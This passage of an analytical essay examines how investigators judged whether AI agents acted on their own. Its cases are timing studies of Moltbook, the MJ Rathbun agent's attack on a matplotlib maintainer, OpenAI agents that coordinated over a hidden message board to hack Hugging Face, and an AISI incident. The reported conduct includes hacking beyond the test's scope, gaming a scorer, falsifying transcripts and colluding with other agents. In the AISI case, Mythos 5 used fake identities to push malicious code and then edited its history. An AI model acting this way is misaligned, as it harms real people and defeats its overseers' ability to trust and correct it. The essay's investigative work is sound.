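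Li separately calculated the share for 30 January to 2 February, at the height of the excitement, and found that only 9.2% of active authors looked autonomous. The outage can't have caused much of this, because it creates a gap in an account's posting record only if the account posted both before and after it. People plausibly interfered with their agents most when Moltbook was in the news. But that was also when most owners were installing, testing and restarting new agents, which disrupts the timing even if nobody requests a post.

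### Tracing six viral themes

Li searched for keywords on six famous themes, found the earliest post or comment on each, and looked up its author's CoV. Li then compared how common each theme was before the outage and after the restart. These are the results in the expanded version:

| Theme | CoV of first author | Fall in share of posts | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Above 1.0 | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
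| Crustafarianism | Above 1.0 | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Above 1.0 | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | 0.88 | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | No score | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | No score | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the accounts that started a theme had a score, and only 15.3% of scored accounts are in the autonomous group. If one picked four scored accounts at random, there would be about a 51% chance that none was in that group, so this finding is unsurprising.

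The keywords are crude. The search for consciousness includes "existence", and the search for hostility includes "humans are", which could also appear in friendly posts. The hostility search would miss a post that said only "No more humans", the slogan that two accounts had posted thousands of times on 31 January. The first post on a subject also isn't necessarily the source of later ones. Li counts 14,783 items about consciousness, and the timing of one early account is very weak evidence about the rest, because many agents run on the same few language models and could have come to the subject separately.

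Li also judged some of these posts by their style. The first consciousness post discussed "error correction" in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which Li considered consistent with careful human writing, but language models easily produce such essays. The author was apparently an agent called Dominus, which had a post on error correction across different fields. Lewis found that on the same night Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, faster than anyone could type it. Dominus's owner may still have asked for the consciousness post, but software was running the account, and the account's high CoV did not reveal that.

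Li argues that the falls in the second-to-last column happened because the themes depended on people, who had to log in again after the restart. The simpler explanation is that the jokes got old. Either would cause a fall, but if logging in was the obstacle, a theme should be rarest just after the restart and recover as owners return.

Hostility to humans did the opposite, falling from 0.43% of posts before the outage to 0.14% after the restart in Li's first version, which followed the site until about 5 February. When Li extended the data to 10 February, the figure for the whole period since the restart dropped to 0.06%. If the two versions counted posts in the same way, the theme must have become even rarer in the later days, when owners had had more time to log in, and this looks like a fad ending.

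Li's explanation also conflicts with the main finding from the shutdown. If human-operated accounts came back first, themes that depended on people should have been especially common after the restart. The phrase "my human", which agents use for their owners, fell almost fourfold, even though Li attributes the phrase to Moltbook's instructions and not to prompting. So a theme can fall sharply for reasons other than owners losing access.

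Other things changed during those days. Promotional posts grew from 20.1% of all posts before the breach to 28.0% just after the restart, which reduced the share of everything else. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February, and agents that switched to it may have written about different things. Zerhoudi and colleagues document that on 8 February Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day.

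Li's classification rule makes this uncertainty matter more. A theme counts as probably human if its first author's CoV is above 1.0 or if its share more than halves after the restart. Hostility to humans meets only the second condition. Under this rule, almost any craze that lasted less than two weeks would count as probably human, except those Li had already attributed to Moltbook's suggestions.

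### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Li has better evidence of human control for comments, and it doesn't rely on CoV. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in the first dataset, or 32.4%. Of those with a usable timestamp, 99.8% were posted on 5 February. Li found 877 posts where more than one of the four had commented, with a median of 12 seconds between their comments. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with a script.

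The four accounts were probably coordinated in some way, since unrelated owners are unlikely to all flood the site on the same day and then stop. It is less clear that they had a single operator. In the expanded version, Li found that their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and acknowledged that this counts against a single operator, though varied templates could also produce it. The 12-second gap is also less remarkable given that fast automated commenters watch the same stream of new posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 52% of posts that drew any comments got their first within a minute.

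The "third of all comments" figure needs qualifying, because Li later put the two-week total at 3.86 million comments and had collected only 11.6% of them. The four accounts' known comments make up about 3.4% of that total, but the accounts may also have written many of the uncollected comments, so their true share is unknown.

This case also shows a tension in how Li reads timing. Li treats machine-like regularity in posts as a sign that no person is involved, but treats machine-like precision in these comments as a sign that a person is behind the accounts. Either reading can be correct for a particular account, because a person has to write and start a script or set up a heartbeat, and the timestamps look mechanical in both cases.

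### Li's caveats and later studies

Li acknowledges that the study has no ground truth, meaning posts known for certain to be either prompted by a person or not, and calls for experiments that would supply it. Li did find that the main patterns held when the CoV thresholds were moved by 0.1 in either direction. The results therefore don't depend on the exact cut-offs, but this check can't show that the groups are labeled correctly.

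Li argues that fooling the method would take sustained effort, because a person would have to keep up four-hour intervals over dozens of posts. But Li also concedes that an operator could schedule prompts at regular intervals, which is more realistic, since ordinary computers have had scheduling tools for decades. Li adds in a closing note that the work was done under "extreme time pressure", with AI tools helping to collect and analyse the data, and that errors may remain.

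Later researchers used similar measures and reached quite different results. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated CoV for the 100 busiest agents that were still active in early March. By their cut-off of 0.7, 99 of the 100 were irregular. These agents typically left less than four minutes between actions, and the busiest took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The researchers read this as strong evidence of automation, with software acting in rapid bursts and then going quiet. Their results show that an account can be both highly irregular and obviously automated. They don't directly test Li's method, because they include comments as well as posts, which Li deliberately avoided.

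*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applies Li's measure alongside a test that combines four signs from an agent's timing. The combined test flags 942 agents, 8.8% of the sample, as possibly under human control, whereas Li classed 54.8% of the agents in Li's own sample as human-influenced. The samples differ, and neither study has confirmed cases to check its results against, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

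As further evidence that most posting was automated, the same study notes that agents posted at all hours, including overnight, and that many gaps between posts were close to OpenClaw's default of 30 minutes. But *Let There Be Claws* found that each of the 20 busiest agents had an uneven daily pattern, and several packed their activity into two to six hours of the day. Agents with such short hours could still produce round-the-clock posting as a group if their owners lived in many time zones. Short hours could mean that a person was prompting the agent, or that it ran on a laptop that somebody closed at night.

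*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports on agents that its researchers ran on Moltbook, so the schedule is known. Each agent was due to wake every 20 minutes for a week, which would make 504 sessions, but completed about 400. When a session ran into server or site limits, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a faster or slower pace, to keep the agent running through the same seven-step checklist. An outsider looking at the timestamps could easily mistake such a restart for a human prompt.

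### What regular timing does show

Lewis agrees with Li that regular posting is a sign of automation across the site, since hardly any person would post on the exact minute of each hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. But Lewis thinks that while regularity can settle whether posting is automated, irregularity is "only evidential."

Even then, regular timing shows only how a post was triggered. An operator could write a manifesto, save it in a file and have software post one line every four hours. The CoV would be close to zero even though a person had written every word. The delegated agency that 10a Labs describes is a less extreme case. The agent posts on its timer, but its owner may have chosen the subject weeks earlier in a configuration file.

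Li's data may contain an example. When Li sorted posts by subject, a group of 156 posts about "CLAW Mint" had a high autonomous share, 64%. Li describes these as technical discussions, but "$CLAW" is also on Li's list of cryptocurrency keywords. Agents that post at even intervals about minting a token probably do so because their owners want the token. If an owner set up the recurring post, the owner requested it, no matter how regular the timing is.

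*Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, uses Li's measure more modestly. It treats regular timing as evidence of "automation-consistent behavior", not of who decided what the software would post.

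## What can public traces show about a single agent?

Timing is more useful when an observer can combine it with other evidence about the same account. The MJ Rathbun case of February 2026 offers an unusual amount of such evidence. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom the agent's account attacked, could study its code, blog, comments and several days of activity, and later a statement from its anonymous operator. Together these make it very likely that software did the work, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the operator asked for the attack.

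### The rejected code

MJ Rathbun worked through an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. The agent proposed replacing a slow function in matplotlib with faster ones. It did so in a pull request, a proposed set of edits that a project's maintainer accepts or closes.

The agent also kept a blog. Its 10 February post, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), treats the pull request as a routine job. The agent first replaced the function in all 52 places it occurred. After the project's automatic tests failed, it cut the change to nine replacements in four files. The post ends with a plan to wait for review.

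Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib requires that a person who understands the change be involved in any new code, and he had written up this task as an exercise for beginners. He explains on The Shamblog that the maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having.

The attack is dated 11 February and runs to about 1,100 words. It accuses Shambaugh of prejudice, guesses that he felt threatened by AI, and cites his own speed improvements to matplotlib as proof of hypocrisy. According to The Shamblog, the attack also presents invented details as fact and uses personal information from elsewhere on the internet. The agent's account then posted a link to the attack under the closed pull request.

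According to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), another post with the same date, the agent looked up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions with GitHub's command-line program, wrote the article, uploaded it and commented on the pull request. It reportedly then deleted the comment because the link was wrong and posted a new one.

This post is a summary written afterwards, although its list of commands makes it look a bit like a log. It mentions no message from an operator, but a model summarising its work could easily leave one out. The two posts' descriptions of the code also conflict, since the later one describes changes in three places in three files. Either the agent had cut the change down again or one of its accounts is wrong.

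The earlier post is more useful as evidence of habit. Both posts have sections headed "What I Learned" and "Next Steps", so the agent apparently wrote up whatever happened on GitHub routinely. That makes it easier to believe that it would blog about a rejection without a specific request, but it doesn't explain why the article was an attack.

### Fifty-nine hours of activity

On 12 February, Shambaugh wrote that "more than likely there was no human telling the AI to do this." He had no evidence about the operator yet. His reason was that people like OpenClaw because they can start an agent and leave it alone for a week. Willison agreed the same day that an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but added that it was "trivial to prompt your bot into doing these kinds of things".

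Shambaugh asked for help analysing the account's activity, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to do it. Shambaugh gathered more data and published the result on The Shamblog. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared 8 hours into this stretch, which also included the original pull request and a later apology.

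Shambaugh took the 59-hour stretch of activity as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It is certainly good evidence that software was running the account, because hardly anyone works that long without sleep. But an operator can message a running agent at any time, and the message doesn't appear on GitHub.

A pattern across a whole account also can't identify the source of a single post, which was the same problem with Li's scores on Moltbook. A person could have uploaded one article by hand while the agent carried on with its other work. The operator evidently had access to the agent's blog, since they later published their own statement there.

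Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have given a clue to when the operator was awake. He put little weight on the result because the agent had spent much of its time replying to people. The plot therefore probably reflected the daily routine of American GitHub users.

The writing style supports the same conclusion as the activity. Shambaugh lists the em dashes, bold type, short lead-in questions, headings and lists, and a uniformly grave tone. The account also produced long, researched posts that contained factual errors, one after another, faster than a person could have written them by hand. This is strong evidence that a model composed the attack, but a model would write the same way if an operator had asked for it.

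Some clues can be read either way even on the simpler question of whether an agent existed. One of Shambaugh's readers traced the account's profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crustaceans, and suspected that a human had chosen it. Another replied that it would be stranger for an OpenClaw agent not to have a crab or lobster reference in its name.

### The apology and a confused comment

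The agent's account published an apology within the 59 hours and attacked nobody else. Shambaugh thinks this doesn't fit an operator who wanted to cause trouble. The attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests to him that no operator was around.

The operator's later statement undermines both points. The operator says that when the agent reported the bad reaction to its article, they answered "you should act more professional". If that message came before the apology, a person at least partly prompted the apology. By this account, the operator also knew about the article and left it online, so they were not absent.

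In a later GitHub comment, the agent wrote that after the matplotlib incident, "MJ" had told it to work out issues with maintainers and to stop wasting tokens (the pieces of text that model companies charge for) on arguments. But it also identified MJ as its own account, as if it had deployed and instructed itself.

Shambaugh at first called the comment confused and advised against giving it much weight, but his final assessment lists the agent's comments about late guidance among the evidence for autonomy. His first judgement was better, because the model's only record of earlier sessions is its files, and outsiders could not check whether those files recorded when the guidance arrived.

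### The operator comes forward

Six days after the attack, an anonymous person claiming to be the agent's operator published a statement on its blog. The Shamblog reprints parts of it. The operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with no access to their own files, and gave it its own accounts. They told it to set up scheduled tasks for nearly everything, including checking GitHub for mentions of itself, and to blog frequently so they could follow its work without getting messages.

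This explains the blogging habit and the regular activity. It also means a person had asked for blog posts in general, though by this account nobody asked for the post about Shambaugh.

Shambaugh noticed that the statement uses curly apostrophes (Unicode U+2019), while the agent's posts use straight ones (U+0027). He infers that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor, which often curls apostrophes automatically, and pasted it into the blog. The statement also has spelling mistakes and is more rambling than the agent's posts.

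These differences suggest that a person wrote the statement and a model wrote the attack. They could be faked, because anyone can change an apostrophe or misspell a word. Even if they are genuine, they are evidence only of who wrote each text, not of whether the operator ordered the attack. An operator who had ordered it would write a denial with the same features.

Shambaugh's copy of the operator's denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" in a list of things the operator did not do. A "not" is almost certainly missing, since the claims before and after it are denials. Still, the most important evidence about the operator's role is this anonymous statement, and read literally, it is an admission that the operator directed the agent.

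### Should anyone believe the operator?

There are some good reasons to believe the operator's account. The operator could have stayed silent, and Shambaugh counts it in their favour that they came forward. They also admit to things that make them look careless, such as telling the agent "you respond, dont ask me" when it reported comments on its work. Someone inventing a flattering story would probably have claimed closer supervision. A planned stunt is also less likely because there was little reason to expect a blog post about a rejected pull request to become famous.

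On the other hand, an operator who had ordered the attack would have a strong motive to deny it, since a denial would make deliberate harassment look like negligence. Admitting to some carelessness would do the operator less harm than admitting to harassment, so the unflattering details are weaker evidence of honesty than they first seem. Because the operator is anonymous, they would also lose very little if someone proved the statement false.

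The statement doesn't entirely match the agent's comment, either. The operator says that when the agent reported the negative feedback, they replied only that "you should act more professional". The agent quoted two other pieces of guidance, about working things out with maintainers and not wasting tokens. These may have come later, the model may have made them up, or the operator may have given more instructions than they remember or admit.

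The six-day delay is hard to interpret. Shambaugh takes it as a sign of little remorse, and so as evidence that the operator directed the attack. Yet he also lists their eventually coming forward as evidence that they didn't. An operator who was merely careless might well have hesitated too, with so many angry people looking for them. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." It is grudging, but an operator could have apologized that way whether or not they directed the attack.

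The delay matters mainly because, by the time the operator wrote, Shambaugh had already published his theory that the agent might have edited its own personality file until it became combative. The operator had time to read this and write a statement that fit. They may not have done so, but because they could have, their story's agreement with the theory is not independent confirmation of it.

Shambaugh had also asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to prove it by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sensible check against impostors, but it would show only that the person controls the account now, not what they told the agent the week before.

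There was also a possible financial motive. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story took off on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Shambaugh thinks opportunists with no connection to the agent more likely created it, and the timing supports this, since anyone reading the site could have done so by then.

### What the personality file adds

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was. The file has none of the elaborate tricks people often use to get around a model's safety training. It instructs the agent to have strong opinions, to "call things out" and not to let humans or AI intimidate it. It also includes the line "Don't be an asshole," but no instruction to ask before publishing.

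The agent's post *My Internals* contains the same text, except for the last several lines. Shambaugh treats this match as support for the operator's story, though he acknowledges that the whole document may be made up. The operator controlled both the file and the blog and could have supplied both copies.

If the file is genuine, it makes an unrequested attack more plausible, but also a requested one, at least if the operator wrote the combative lines. Someone who wants an agent that never backs down might also tell it to hit back.

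It is also unclear who wrote those lines. "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" look like a person typed them, while other lines read more like a model's writing. The file's instructions require the agent to tell its user about any changes, yet the operator couldn't date some of the key lines. The agent may have failed to report its edits, the operator may not have paid attention, or the operator may have written the lines and preferred not to say so.

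### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh eventually put numbers on the possibilities, although he thinks the answer matters little to anyone but safety researchers:

| What happened | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote the attack without the operator directing, reviewing or approving it | 75% |
| The operator told the agent to write it, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% |
| There was no agent, and a person wrote the attack or got it from a chatbot | 5% |

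His 75% covers two scenarios. In one, the operator wrote the combative SOUL.md more or less as published, and the attack was a foreseeable result of negligence. In the other, the agent itself gradually changed the file, influenced by its starting instructions and what it read, including posts on Moltbook. He gives no separate odds for the two and suspects a mixture, in which the operator supplied several lines and the agent made some edits and additions.

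The 75% depends partly on what he counts as autonomous operation. In an earlier post, he grouped a SOUL.md instruction to retaliate with a direct order to write the attack. In the final version, he counts a combative file written by the operator as autonomous operation. The published file has no explicit order to retaliate, so the new classification is reasonable. But a reader who thinks "Don't stand down" is close enough to such an order would move some of the 75% into the second row.

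Shambaugh bases the 5% partly on Li's study. He cites it as estimating that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots, though he adds that this might include people prompting their agents. But the 54% is only the share of scored accounts with irregular timing, which Shambaugh treats as proof that humans were posing as bots. The figure also concerns a different website, so it should have almost no effect on the odds for MJ Rathbun.

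### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows why so much evidence can leave the main question open. To update a belief, multiply the probability of each explanation before seeing the evidence by the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true. Then divide each product by the total, so that the results add up to 100%:

P(explanation | evidence) = P(evidence | explanation) × P(explanation) ÷ P(evidence)

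Take the 59 hours of regular activity as the evidence, and start with the three explanations equally likely. The chances in the third column are illustrative, since nobody has measured them:

| Explanation | Before | Chance of this activity | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that nobody directed to attack | 33.3% | 0.50 | 0.167 | 52% |
| Agent that received one short instruction to attack | 33.3% | 0.45 | 0.150 | 47% |
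| Person posing as an agent throughout | 33.3% | 0.01 | 0.003 | 1% |

It is now very unlikely that a person is posing as an agent, because people need sleep. The relative chances of the other two explanations have barely changed. One short message takes a few seconds to type and needn't interrupt an agent's schedule, so both explanations predict nearly the same activity. The ratio of their chances, 0.50 to 0.45, is only 1.11.

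The writing style and speed of the posts are further signs that a model did the work. Both remaining explanations already assume this, so these signs wouldn't help much in choosing between them, and it would be a mistake to count each as separate evidence for an undirected attack.

The operator's denial is evidence for an undirected attack, but perhaps only weak evidence. Suppose, again for illustration, that an operator who comes forward would deny ordering the attack 95% of the time if they hadn't ordered it, and 70% of the time if they had. The denial then favours an undirected attack by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36. Multiplying this by 1.11 gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, or 60% against 40% if we ignore the small chance that there was no agent.

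Shambaugh's odds are 75 to 20, or 3.75 to 1. Someone using these numbers would reach those odds if they thought an undirected attack was about two and a half times as likely as a directed one before considering the activity or the denial. They could also trust the operator more. If an operator who had ordered the attack would deny it only 30% of the time, the denial alone would favour an undirected attack by more than 3 to 1.

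So most of the difference between 50% and 75% comes from judgements about how often an OpenClaw agent attacks someone unasked, and how often an operator orders an attack and then lies about it. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case of this kind on which to base those judgements. His 75% is a reasonable personal estimate, but someone else could reasonably say 55% from the same evidence.

### The missing record

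The record that could settle the matter is the agent's transcript from the closing of the pull request to the publication of the attack, including every message from the operator. The most important part is whatever the model read just before it began researching Shambaugh. Here are some possibilities, of which only the second uses words that the operator admits to having sent:

| What the transcript might contain | What it would mean |
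|---|---|
| A scheduled task tells the agent to check GitHub, and it finds the closed request | The attack was autonomous |
| The agent reports the closed request, and the operator answers "you respond, dont ask me" | A person asked for a response, but the model chose to make it an attack |
| The operator writes "call him out on the blog" | The attack was human-directed |
| The agent shows the operator a draft, and the operator answers "fine, post it" | The attack was human-directed, even though it was the model's idea |

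All four could leave identical traces on GitHub. The second is a real possibility even if the operator is honest, because they say they usually gave that sort of answer when the agent told them about a comment. The attack would then still count as autonomous, since nobody requested or approved it, but a person would have set it off.

A dated history of SOUL.md would show whether the operator or the agent made the file combative. Shambaugh asked for this history before the operator came forward. The history wouldn't show whether the operator ordered the attack, because the operator could give that order without changing the file.

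Shambaugh had neither record when he gave his odds. He could examine only the agent's activity on GitHub. The companies whose models the agent used may have kept some of its requests, but the operator reports having switched between several providers so that no single company would see everything the agent was doing.

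## What do private logs add?

In the MJ Rathbun case, the record that might have settled who ordered the attack stayed with an anonymous operator. Outsiders did get to read such records in another case. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face investigated first, using its own logs. OpenAI then recognised the agents as its own, and later let researchers from two other organisations read what the agents had done and how they had reasoned.

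### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

The company based this on a log of more than 17,000 events over three days, or about four a minute without a break, which nobody does by hand. The actions came from a swarm of sandboxes (temporary, isolated computing environments), and the system controlling them moved between public services by itself. An ordinary script could also produce that speed and volume, as one probably did in the "No more humans" flood on Moltbook. But this intruder worked its way through several internal systems over a weekend, which is hard to script in advance for a network the programmer has never seen.

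Hugging Face also needed AI to read the log. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

Hugging Face could not tell from the log which model was behind the attack or who operated it. It considered two possibilities, a commercial model that somebody had tricked past its safeguards and a downloadable model with no restrictions. Neither was right, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. Hugging Face came closer when it wrote that the software appeared to be built on a framework for security research, since the agents were taking a security test.

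More importantly, "autonomous" described how the attack ran. If a criminal had picked Hugging Face as the target and left the rest to agents, the attack would have been human-directed, but the log could have looked much the same. Hugging Face seems to have had something like this in mind. It wrote of "the attacker", reported the incident to law enforcement and compared it to the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting.

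The Philadelphia police had only one message to study, while Hugging Face had thousands of events. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website. The tip ended up as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They could not have identified the source themselves, because a false tip from a model looks just like one from a prankster. Treating it as spam was reasonable, but it left little reason to ask who had sent it.

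### What OpenAI could see

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says it detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. While investigating, it found Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. On 20 July it concluded that the activity was probably connected to the intrusion, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

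So within two days of looking, OpenAI could answer a question that Hugging Face could not answer from its log. But OpenAI had held relevant records for weeks. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders followed up an alert and found agents misusing an internal service during a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of that service. OpenAI shut it down, made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

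OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended". Like the denial from MJ Rathbun's operator, this statement comes from the party responsible for the agents. Unlike the operator, OpenAI isn't anonymous, and it has far more to lose from a false statement. It also had little to gain from ordering an attack on Hugging Face. These are good reasons to believe OpenAI, but they concern motive, and an outsider could have given them without seeing the logs.

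### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI then let in three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The plan was for two days, but they spent six at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. These included the models' raw reasoning, the working text a model produces before it acts.

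METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes an attack by hundreds of agents that communicated with each other, rather than by one attacker with a swarm of machines. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks and meant to keep them apart, but roughly 1,200 found a shared message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose anti-hacking filters had been switched off by OpenAI for the test.

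METR traced the agents' instructions to two sources. All or nearly all of the agents began with a task from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Once they reached the message board, they also took requests and assignments from other agents. On this account, no person told them to attack Hugging Face.

Someone who read only one transcript might have reached the opposite conclusion. They would see an agent receive an order and carry it out, but they would need the other transcripts to see that the order came from another agent. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that started with this coordinator.

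To find out how complete its data was, METR also drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From the results, it estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. If a person had been posting orders there, those messages would have matched no agent's transcript.

The check can't completely rule out that a person ordered the attack. The researchers counted about 63,000 messages, not including files. One percent of that is 630, and a single message would be enough to order an attack. But most transcripts were missing small pieces, which is a much more likely explanation for any unmatched messages. The researchers could also trace how the attack grew out of the agents' earlier projects on the board. This is far better evidence than Shambaugh had about MJ Rathbun, since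 everything he knew was consistent with one unseen message from the operator.

### A goal people set and a target nobody chose

People at OpenAI still made many of the decisions that led to the attack:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Test how well the models can hack | OpenAI |
| Switch off safeguards during the test | OpenAI |
| Allow only one specified route to each solution | OpenAI, in the instructions |
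| Resume the tests on 7 July | OpenAI |
| Look for ways to fool the scoring | The agents |
| Attack Hugging Face | The agents |
| Divide up the work | The agents, often through a coordinator |

OpenAI switched off the safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent was instructed to break into a target program through one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. By accident, breaking in that way was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the target programs. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for another way to get a passing score.

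METR and OpenAI give slightly different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, since many were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI writes that agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Different agents may have had different reasons. In both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, and no person had suggested the attack.

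Many of the agents also changed the goal they were given. OpenAI asked them to solve a problem, and they ended up trying to look as if they had solved it.

The attack therefore lies between choosing one's own means to a standing goal and acting against instructions. The agents knew about the limits on their task and discussed them at length. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought the research would be useful and they tended to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. In the case of Summer Yue's inbox, by contrast, the agent had apparently lost the instruction before it started deleting emails.

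### What the transcripts leave open

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, limiting it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked METR to add, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded the agents' use of message boards in May, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

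That last exclusion limits what the finding about human direction can explain. One researcher pointed out to METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might be why they treated messages on the board as instructions. OpenAI's report adds that the research model was in training while agents had an unintended message board and unintended internet access. The attack still counts as autonomous, because training a model is not the same as ordering an attack. But transcripts from one week in July can't show how far training had prepared the agents to behave this way.

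OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations from the raw reasoning to thirty and removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some judgement calls during drafting, but it stands by its findings.

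Anthropic has agreed to broader terms with METR for an investigation of its own cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation but was actually connected to the internet. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could look for the same behaviour before and after them, which OpenAI's limits largely ruled out. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks.

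Agents had also falsified some of the records, a problem that wider access wouldn't solve. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries showing one action when the agent had taken another. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer that they believed would read their transcripts, although OpenAI had set up no such scorer. METR saw no sign in the agents' reasoning that they were trying to deceive people.

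All the falsified entries that METR found were small tests and easy to spot. More careful falsification would be harder to find, and the researchers say they can't rule it out. The copy of the message board may also be incomplete or altered. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained enough control over the system holding the messages to edit or delete them. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed anything important. A second copy that the agents could not reach would have removed this doubt.

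Still, the falsified entries are only weak evidence of a hidden human order. The agents were trying to make their solutions look legitimate, and deleting a person's instructions would not have helped. They also showed little interest in altering the record of their reasoning, where such an order would probably have left traces.

Perhaps a bigger weakness is that people read very little of the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked what they could by hand. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.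 The researchers noticed no outright lies, but aren't confident that they would have.

### Running the scenario again

Even a complete and accurate transcript records only one course of events. Suppose an agent attacks someone and writes in its reasoning that the target isn't real. The transcript can't show whether the agent would have stopped if it had known the target was real. An investigator can test this with a replay, restarting the agent from shortly before the attack with one fact changed and everything else the same. If the agent behaves differently, the new fact is the reason.

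METR could not do this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had restricted access to the model after the incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did it after an incident of its own in the same month.

AISI tested seven models on a hacking challenge in 122 runs, deliberately leaving internet access on and the models' filters against hacking off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

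In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. This reverses the problem on Moltbook, where people could pose as agents. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An outsider studying the public traces would have seen what looked like several people and a partly rewritten history.

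AISI reports that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, though nobody had told it not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. As with the impossible tasks at OpenAI, this may have encouraged the agent to look for other routes. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because in some runs the agent did the same even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

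Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". The obvious explanation was that it had mistaken real people for part of the exercise, and AISI used replay to test this. AISI (2026) published a summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on 23 October, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give the full results. The procedure had four steps:

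1. The researchers took the original transcript up to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and compacted that transcript into a summary.
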